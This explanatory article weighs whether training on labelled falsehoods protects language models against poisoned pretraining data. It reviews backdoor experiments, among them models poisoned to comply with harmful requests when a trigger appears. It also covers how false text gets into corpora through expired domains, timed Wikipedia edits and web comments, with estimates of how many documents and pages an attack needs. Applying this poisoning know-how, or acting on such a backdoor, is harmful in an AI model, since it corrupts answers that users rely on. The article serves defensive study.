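# Can Training on Labelled Falsehoods Protect Language Models from Poisoned Pretraining Data?

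## What are poisoned pretraining data and labelled falsehoods?

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change what the trained model says or does. It is possible because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on text that they did not write and mostly have not read. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An adversary who publishes the right documents where developers will collect them may therefore influence a model without access to the developers' computers.

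One proposed remedy is to train the model further on false claims that are explicitly labelled as false and usually corrected, in the hope that it will learn to reject falsehoods in general. Its proponents call this immunisation, by analogy with vaccination. They designed it to counter ordinary misinformation, such as the myths and hoaxes found in any collection of web text, and did not test it on a deliberately poisoned model. There is therefore no direct evidence yet on whether it protects against poisoning, and an indirect answer has to start from how models learn.

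### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in each document. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, style and many facts. It also learns errors, because the training objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The corpus is too large for people to check. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 260 billion tokens to pretrain a model of 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

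A freshly pretrained model continues documents, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of instructions with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. Preference training usually follows, in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers also run continued pretraining, which uses raw documents and the original next-token objective, for instance to bring a model up to date.

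An outsider can add text to the pretraining corpus by publishing or editing web pages before the developer collects them. Continued pretraining on fresh web text gives outsiders another chance to do this. The developer picks the examples for fine-tuning and preference training, so an attacker needs some way into that process. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. Pretraining is still the easiest stage to attack, and the developer has more control over the data used later. Immunisation tries to use that later data to undo, or at least contain, the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

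### Planted claims and backdoors

A planted claim is a specific falsehood that the attacker wants the model to assert to anyone who asks. The standard example comes from medicine. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report, describes how researchers at New York University and several other institutions made a model give wrong answers to medical questions by replacing a tiny share of its training tokens. A patient may get the false answer by asking an ordinary question, with no special wording. The model may also add to the falsehood. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, language models frequently elaborate on false health claims with causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which make the claims more plausible and easier to remember.

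A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase that ordinary users would never type. Souly and colleagues created one using documents that contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Models pretrained on a corpus that included a few hundred of these documents produced gibberish when the input contained the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers also trained models to respond to a trigger by switching from English to German, or by complying with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

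Backdoors are hard to find by testing, because the model behaves normally for a developer who does not know the trigger. A more basic problem for immunisation is that some backdoors involve no false claim. A fact-checker can mark a planted claim false and write a correction, but when a trigger makes the model produce gibberish or obey a harmful request, it is not obvious what the labelled falsehood would be.

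### Poisoning is not retrieval

Many chatbots search the web while answering. The software fetches pages, adds their text to the user's question and has the model write an answer from both. A false page can mislead a chatbot this way without changing the model's parameters, so the error should go away once the page drops out of the search results. Poisoning changes the parameters during training, so taking the page down afterwards does not undo its effect.

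Public discussion often treats the two as the same. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the "Pravda network", a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russian actors were "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods that training sets and search indexes would pick up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, and of the 416 answers they collected, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from prompts about narrow claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which credible sources are so scarce that a search turns up poor ones.

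That seems a reasonable reading of the citations, but they are weaker evidence about poisoning, because answers from a chatbot that uses a search engine cannot show on their own what the model learned in training. The same caution applies to a more recent test by the think tank Demos, which Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Demos questioned five models about 50 narratives from a sanctioned Russian organisation. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the organisation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In some, they cited its articles as evidence, which looks more like retrieval than memory. These incidents show that people are trying to get falsehoods into chatbots' answers, but not that anyone has succeeded through the pretraining corpus.

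### Immunisation and its origin in psychology

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the remedy. It proposes fine-tuning on a vaccine corpus, a set of fact-checked false claims, each with a label saying that it is false and a correction. The paper concedes that without the label, "immunization becomes poison". The vaccine corpus makes up 5–10% of the fine-tuning tokens, and ordinary truthful data make up the rest. The training objective penalises the model for endorsing a false claim and rewards it for giving the correction or declining. The developer spreads the false claims across the fine-tuning run and quarantines them, storing them separately with records of where each came from, so that nobody later mistakes them for facts.

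Raza and colleagues contrast training on labelled falsehoods with two existing practices, filtering and RLHF. Filtering removes false documents from the corpus, but a model that was never trained on a falsehood has not learned to reject it. RLHF favours truthful answers, but only as one aim alongside others such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Labelled falsehoods give the model a direct signal about what is false. In the paper's experiments, immunised models rejected more false claims that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

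The idea comes from inoculation theory in psychology. McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) studied "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people have never had to defend them. Some participants read weak arguments against a truism together with refutations, and others read only arguments in its favour. A few days later, everyone read a strong attack on the truism. Belief weakened least among those who had read the refuted arguments. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students and largely confirmed the result. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments.

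Later work targeted manipulation techniques rather than particular claims. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos that warn viewers that others may try to manipulate them, explain a trick such as the false dichotomy, and give a harmless example of it. Across seven studies with nearly 30,000 participants, viewers became better at spotting the tricks. In the one field study, on YouTube, the effect was small and fell just short of the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. Immunisation is also meant to generalise. Raza and colleagues want the model to learn how misinformation sounds, so that it also rejects claims outside the vaccine corpus.

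Psychologists disagree about how well inoculation works in people. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of experiments on one popular inoculation game. In most of them, players became more suspicious of headlines in general, including true ones, but no better at telling true from false. A fine-tuned model could fail in the same way, rejecting more true claims along with the false ones.

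### Where the analogy is loose

The biggest difference is timing. Psychologists warn people before the attack arrives, whereas a developer who immunises a model during fine-tuning does so after the model has been trained on the whole pretraining corpus, including the poison. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, distinguish "prophylactic" inoculation from "therapeutic" inoculation, which treats people who already hold the unwanted view. Immunisation against poisoned pretraining data is nearly always therapeutic, although the word "vaccine" suggests prevention. There is some reason for pessimism about late treatment in people. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a robust "continued influence effect", in which a correction lowers belief in a falsehood, but not to the level of people who never encountered it.

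Participants in these experiments also differ from a poisoned model in their initial beliefs. Fransen and colleagues kept only students who already believed the truisms fairly firmly, and the treatment was meant to strengthen that belief. A model may have read little about an obscure topic except the planted text, so it may have no true belief to strengthen. Another difference is motivation. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* explains that resistance in people depends on a sense of threat, the recognition that their position is open to attack, which prompts them to prepare a defence. Fine-tuning has no clear counterpart to this. It changes the parameters directly, and the model does not look for better arguments between training runs.

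A model reads a warning in the prompt before it reads the falsehood, which is the same order used with humans. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Beyond Belief*, on models that could make payments, send messages and use other simulated tools. They showed the models false notices containing requests for harmful actions. For Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash, a simple forewarning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% of cases. It also cut the completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%, so much of the gain may have come from a general reluctance to act. The notices were in the prompt, much like a retrieved page, so the result does not directly apply to claims a model learned during pretraining.

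### Four cases, and the question of timing

Whether immunisation protects against poisoning depends on how the attack relates to the contents of the vaccine corpus. For example, an attacker might plant the false claim that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy.

| Case | What the developer has in the vaccine corpus | What immunisation would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed claim | The claim about this drug, marked false | Override one particular thing the model learned in pretraining |
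| Neighbouring claim | Other false claims about drug safety, but not this one | Carry the rejection over to similar claims |
| Remote claim | Only political hoaxes, say | Get the model to reject a falsehood unlike any it was shown |
| Backdoor | False claims of any sort, while the attack depends on a trigger | Remove a behaviour that no item in the corpus describes |

A planted claim that is also among the labelled falsehoods is the easiest case and probably the least useful. The developer has to know what the attacker planted, and could also use that knowledge to search the corpus for the offending documents. Raza and colleagues require more than this. They write that a model that rejects only the claims in its vaccine corpus "offers no protection" against the rest.

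Their hope for neighbouring and remote claims depends on misinformation having a shared style. They argue that it has recurring features, such as hedged assertions, invented citations and emotional language, which a model can learn to recognise. That may well be true of rumours, but it is less certain for an adversary, who can write the false claim about the drug in the plain style of a package leaflet.

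The distinction mattered in an early experiment on people. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) gave 168 students messages about health truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale without an attack and 9.94 after an attack alone. When students first read refutations of the arguments the attack would use, belief averaged 12.16 after the attack. When the attack used new arguments, belief averaged 9.96, about the same as with no defence. However, *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a later meta-analysis in which refuting different arguments worked as well as refuting the same ones. McGuire suspected that his students had no time to find supporting arguments of their own because they met the defence and the attack in one two-hour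 session. If he was right, a delay between the two would help people but not a model.

Timing is a consideration in the first three cases and may matter for backdoors too. McGuire also gave some students the refutations after the attack. He expected this to work better, because people who have just seen a belief attacked should care more about defending it, but he found no appreciable difference. Immunisation of a model normally comes after pretraining, so it has to undo any poison the model has already learned. In principle, a developer could instead put labelled falsehoods into the pretraining corpus, or immunise a model before continued pretraining on new web text. The effect of any immunisation that comes before the poison has to last through all the training that follows, including training on the poison.

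## How hard is it to plant false text in a training corpus?

Immunisation matters as a defence against poisoning only if poison can get into the corpus. An outsider's text has to be on a page that a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) visits, survive the processing that turns raw pages into a corpus, and occur often enough to change the trained model. Researchers have estimated how hard each step is separately, using simulations, stored copies of web pages and models they trained themselves. None of the studies put poison on the live web, where it could have ended up in other people's models.

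### Expired domains and Wikipedia copies

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do so.

One attack targeted image datasets. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the makers of several large datasets published only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures from those addresses. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new pictures. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries each. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures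 from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and a model trained on the result misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

A buyer of domains could change the pictures but not the captions, so this attack is little evidence of how hard it is to plant false text. The other attack plants false text in Wikipedia, which does not allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia that developers use for training. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the copy stays in that copy. An attacker could time the edit because the copying follows a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit records that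 an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in one copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers doubt that anyone would reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders.

They also checked whether anyone had already used the domain attack, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the two datasets they examined, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. However, checking hashes also rejects images that their owners have harmlessly resized or recompressed. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched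 their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted moderators had reviewed recent edits.

Neither remedy works on the open web. An ordinary web page has no trusted original to compare it with and no moderator to revert a false edit, and its owner can rewrite it completely at any time.

### From a comment box to the corpus

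Most pretraining text comes from those ordinary pages, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open corpus, while Wikipedia made up 0.067% of its documents. An attacker does not control most of these pages, but many let visitors post comments. The researchers estimated how often such a comment would end up in the finished corpus.

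They multiplied three probabilities: that a page accepts outside text, that the text survives the page's conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the corpus's filters. To estimate the first, they searched 181,857 archived pages for comment sections. For the other two, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the software used for Dolma 3. The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

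| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the overall figure is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

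Hardly any of this loss comes from the filters detecting poison. They score whole pages, and a few dozen words under a long article barely change the score. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from pages with planted comments significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. That result is also consistent with survival depending mostly on the rest of the page, which the attacker did not write.

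The figure of 0.13% could be too high because it counts every page with comments, including those where a stranger cannot post. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with a comment system, of which 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker confined to those pages would have a success rate nearer 0.03%. Spam filters and human moderators would lower it further, but nobody has measured by how much, because the researchers posted comments only on their own test sites. The estimate is also based on one set of data filters. Commercial developers rarely disclose theirs, which may be stricter or laxer.

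Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages rather than of a finished corpus, and the figure assumes an attacker comments on every page that has comments. Still, it illustrates that a developer who guards only the well-known sources leaves nearly all of the corpus unguarded.

### Why advertisements fail

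Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements does not work as a way to plant text, even though anyone can pay to have a message appear on thousands of other people's sites. Advertisements are left out as a side effect of how Common Crawl saves pages. When a page first loads, its advertising space is empty until a script runs an auction among advertisers and fetches the winner's material. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running scripts, so it saves the empty space. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, nearly all the rest were unclassifiable, and none contained a text advertisement.

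Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most ad slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% put any text into the page itself, and that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner places by hand. Those may well reach a corpus, but an attacker would have to arrange them with one publisher at a time.

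The same quirk has hindered at least one propaganda operation. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for traces of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Common Crawl had visited many of the group's sites, but their articles load by script, and every archived page that the investigators checked had no article text. Press releases on the same sites load without scripts. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, completed one of these releases almost word for word when the investigators gave it the start.

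### How many documents an attack needs

An attacker can therefore get some text into a corpus, but whether that matters depends on how much text an attack needs. Until recently, researchers expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. Earlier experiments, for example, let the attacker control 0.1% of it. If the percentage needed were the same for every model, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

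Souly and colleagues tested the assumption with the gibberish backdoor described earlier. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text, which made eight set-ups in total. For each set-up, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

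To measure the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

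Smaller experiments gave similar results. For the English-to-German backdoor, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

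The experiments show convincingly that, within the range they cover, a bigger corpus does not dilute this kind of poison. The minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and a more complicated behaviour might need more. The models were smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers did not test whether the pretrained backdoors would survive the full fine-tuning that a commercial model receives.

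### Why the number does not carry over to planted claims

This is probably because the trigger string appears nowhere else in the corpus. The clean documents contain nothing about what should follow it, so adding billions of them would not train the model to unlearn the association.

Unlike the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, planting a false claim may take more documents as the corpus grows. Suppose again that the attacker wants a model to say that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. The corpus may already contain package leaflets, clinical guidelines and patients' questions that all say otherwise, and the attacker has to compete with them. A larger corpus will probably contain more of them. Souly and colleagues did not test planted claims, so this is an inference from the difference between the two attacks. Graf and colleagues provide some support for it. They trained models on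 comments favouring one brand over another and found that the effect before fine-tuning generally grew with the comments' share of the training tokens.

If hardly anyone has written about a claim, a few planted documents might be enough, because there is little other text to compete with them. This is the training-corpus equivalent of the "data void" that Alyukov and colleagues described in search results. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims that have already spread, and some of the claims in their test were so obscure that nobody had publicly debunked them. The falsehoods that are easiest to plant may therefore be the least likely to appear in a vaccine corpus, and the developer would have to rely on immunisation generalising from other claims.

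### A combined estimate for backdoors

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the corpus to plant a backdoor, and who succeeds on 0.13% of pages, has to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Only about 6,500 of those would have comments. If the attacker can use only pages that accept posts without an account, the number to try rises to more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower success rate than they measured and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting.

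That is a rough indication of scale, and it probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because the two studies used different poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, while Graf and colleagues' comments were in normal English and averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 such comments would contain about 3% as much text as the documents that created the backdoor, and nobody has shown that this is enough. Longer comments made of random characters might affect the model more, but they would also be more likely to fail the rules on symbols and word length, or to attract a moderator's attention.

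If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, as estimated, and Wikipedia made up 0.067% of a corpus, only about 0.004% of the corpus's documents would be affected. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 6.5% is hundreds of thousands. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, an attacker could poison a thousandth as many articles and still place enough for a backdoor.

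### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence models at scale is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues disagree about its effect on chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites, with most of the articles copied from state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reports up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

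There is also some evidence of intent. NewsGuard's report, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He may have been expressing a hope or seeking money from the officials, and his remark doesn't show what the network has achieved.

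The Alliance for Securing Democracy states as fact that Pravda's articles have entered the training data of major chatbots, and cites NewsGuard's audit. But the audit tested the chatbots' answers, not their training data. According to Gizmodo, the ten chatbots debunked the false claims in 48.22% of answers, and seven cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they retrieved the articles when answering.

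Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. But their own results do not show where the errors came from. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link in support. The other 17 must have had another source, perhaps a different website or something the model learned in training. Data voids are therefore a good explanation for the Pravda citations but a weaker one for the wrong answers that did not cite Pravda.

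The DFRLab investigation is more useful here because it looked at training data directly. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. The archive developers use to build their corpora therefore contains far more Pravda pages than the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. But those pages contain no trigger, and on the war in Ukraine they compete with a vast amount of other reporting.

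It is still unknown whether any model has learned from the Pravda network's articles. The investigators tested for memorisation by giving a model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. They used the version of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, since such training can hide what a model remembers. Its training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not settle the question.

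Meta's model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a covert Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models mostly memorise text they see repeatedly.

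The RT article is the clearest case of state propaganda passing into a model's parameters, but it falls short of a successful poisoning. RT published it openly for human readers, and a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence will not necessarily assert the article's claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data have "already been compromised". It also claims, without having tested any method of correction, that once harmful text is in a model's parameters the only fix is to retrain from the beginning. If this assumption were right, immunisation could not work.

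Propaganda can also reach a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. Although a link doesn't contain the false text, an editor who relies on the linked page may repeat its claim in an article, which developers are much less likely to filter out than the Pravda page itself.

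### Other campaigns in 2026

The campaigns reported in 2026 appear to have mostly affected retrieval. In its test of a sanctioned Russian organisation's claims, discussed earlier, the think tank Demos found what it calls "RAG poisoning". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of a search. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of the study, Demos uses the term for placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search the web. Of the 3,000 answers Demos collected, 52% directly rebutted the organisation's false claims.

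Another case involved a supposed American think tank with Israeli funding. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, drawing on reporting by *The Guardian*, describes how its website published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, over nine days to try to make chatbots argue for Israel's side. The advertising firm that built the site received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The article warns that such material ends up in models' training data, where its source disappears. That may happen, but the article doesn't test it. Still, the payment suggests that at least one government thinks influence over chatbots is worth paying for.

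Activists also plant false text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to feed future models so much bad data that they become unreliable. One Reddit group devoted to the idea had 46,000 followers by that month, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026 after a bite from the vice president, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo presented this as true.

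The timing suggests that the episode involved retrieval, although AdNews presents it as the poisoning of a language model. The summary included the story soon after the supposed death, and by August someone had apparently corrected it. A claim planted in a pretraining corpus would not have appeared until a developer trained a new model. The posts are still online and may yet end up in a corpus. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is "clearly satire". Human readers can see that at once, but a crawler will save the posts in the same form as any others.

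## What does training on labelled falsehoods achieve?

An outsider can probably get false text into a pretraining corpus, so the value of immunisation depends on how far it generalises beyond the claims in the vaccine corpus. The experiments so far provide evidence on whether training a model to reject some false claims also makes it reject closely and distantly related ones. None used a deliberately poisoned model, so they did not test whether immunisation can override a planted claim.

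### The procedure

In the immunisation pipeline Raza and colleagues describe, the developer first collects truthful data, along with false claims from fact-checking organisations, databases of debunked stories and lists of known hoaxes. These sources will not cover every kind of misinformation, so the developer also generates artificial falsehoods. Reviewers check, label and correct every false claim before the developer mixes it into the fine-tuning data at the 5–10% dose.

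After fine-tuning, the developer checks that the model rejects both known falsehoods and new ones with similar wording. Once the model is in use, staff watch for new false stories and respond with "booster" updates (further rounds of immunisation). Raza and colleagues leave open how often a model would need a booster, and whether each booster could be a small addition or would require repeating the whole fine-tuning.

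They also want the vaccine corpus to cover many subjects and languages, and the rhetorical patterns they think misinformation shares. The patterns they list include hedging, invented citations, emotional language, false presuppositions ("When did the government admit the cover-up?"), false balance between fringe and mainstream views, and mentions of timing that suggest a cause, as when a writer notes that deaths rose shortly after a vaccine came out.

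Much of this is still a plan. The experiments varied the model, the dose and the subject of the claims, but they did not test boosters, other languages, or whether spreading the falsehoods across the training run works better than giving them all at once.

### How it differs from poisoning and other training

Raza and colleagues argue that training a model on labelled falsehoods has the opposite objective to poisoning it, even though both use false claims, because the training rewards the correction and not the falsehood. This does not protect the model if it learns the claim and ignores the label.

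Raza and colleagues accept that careless or dishonest use could turn immunisation into a route for poisoning, so they say developers should record where each falsehood came from and how they used it, keep to claims that experts broadly agree are false, publish their protocols, and let the public report failures. These rules would help an auditor distinguish immunisation from sabotage. But Raza and colleagues also call for publicly verifiable datasets, and an attacker could read the published falsehoods and plant a claim that is not among them.

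Adversarial training, another established technique, looks similar because it also exposes the model to harmful input. The developer usually searches for small changes to the input that make the model fail, such as typos, paraphrases or strings of odd characters, then trains the model on them and repeats the process. Raza and colleagues point out that a model can withstand all of these changes and still endorse a false claim in clean prose. Immunisation addresses the content of the claim, and it can use a fixed list of falsehoods that nobody has tailored to the model's weaknesses. This takes less work, but it is a disadvantage against a poisoner, who does look for weaknesses.

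Preference training dilutes truthfulness among other aims and also needs people to compare many answers, while immunisation reuses existing fact-checks. The results offer some evidence that preference training leaves room for improvement. Meta had already put Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the immunised models, through RLHF, yet before immunisation it rejected fewer than half of the false claims in the test. Immunisation was not compared with an equal amount of extra preference training, so it is unknown which would have helped more.

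### The first trial

The May 2025 version of the paper included a case study on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 false statements about health, science and general knowledge, training it to answer each with a short refutation. They mixed in some truthful questions and answers so that it would keep its general knowledge. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 100 prompts that contained a false premise or invited a misconception. Human evaluators judged 60% of the original model's answers to be truthful, compared with 78% of the fine-tuned model's.

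This is weak evidence of protection against new claims. The researchers say that "many" of the test prompts differed from the training falsehoods, which implies that some did not. The example they print is a question about whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, and the training data included the claim that they do. Also, GPT-2 XL had never been trained to answer questions, so fine-tuning it on almost any set of good answers might have improved its score.

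In the printed example of what counted as success, the original model replied that some people worry about microchips in vaccines "but evidence is limited", and the immunised model replied that vaccines contain none. The second answer is clearly better, but the original model had hedged rather than asserted the falsehood, so part of the improvement may be in how firmly a model denies claims.

### Four models and 1,611 claims

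The January 2026 version, which a conference on neural networks accepted as a position paper, has a larger experiment. Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims with corrections, although the appendix puts the number at 1,847. The political claims came from LIAR, a dataset of fact-checked statements, the health claims from the site Health Feedback, and the science claims from the fact-checkers Snopes and AFP. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful items from SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, so that falsehoods made up 5% of the items. The paper defines the dose as a share of tokens, however, and that share was probably smaller if the SQuAD items included the passages.

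The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and ran two main tests. One was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. The other, the rejection test, measured the percentage of 200 held-out false claims that the model rejected.

| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Rejection before | Rejection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
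| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

Every model improved on both tests, by an average of 12.4 points on TruthfulQA and 30.2 points on rejection, which are large gains for so little training data. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell by only half a point on average. Oddly, three of the four models gained exactly 31.5 points on rejection, or 63 claims out of 200, from different starting points. That could be a coincidence, but it is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

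The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Share of falsehoods | TruthfulQA | Rejection | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untuned model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

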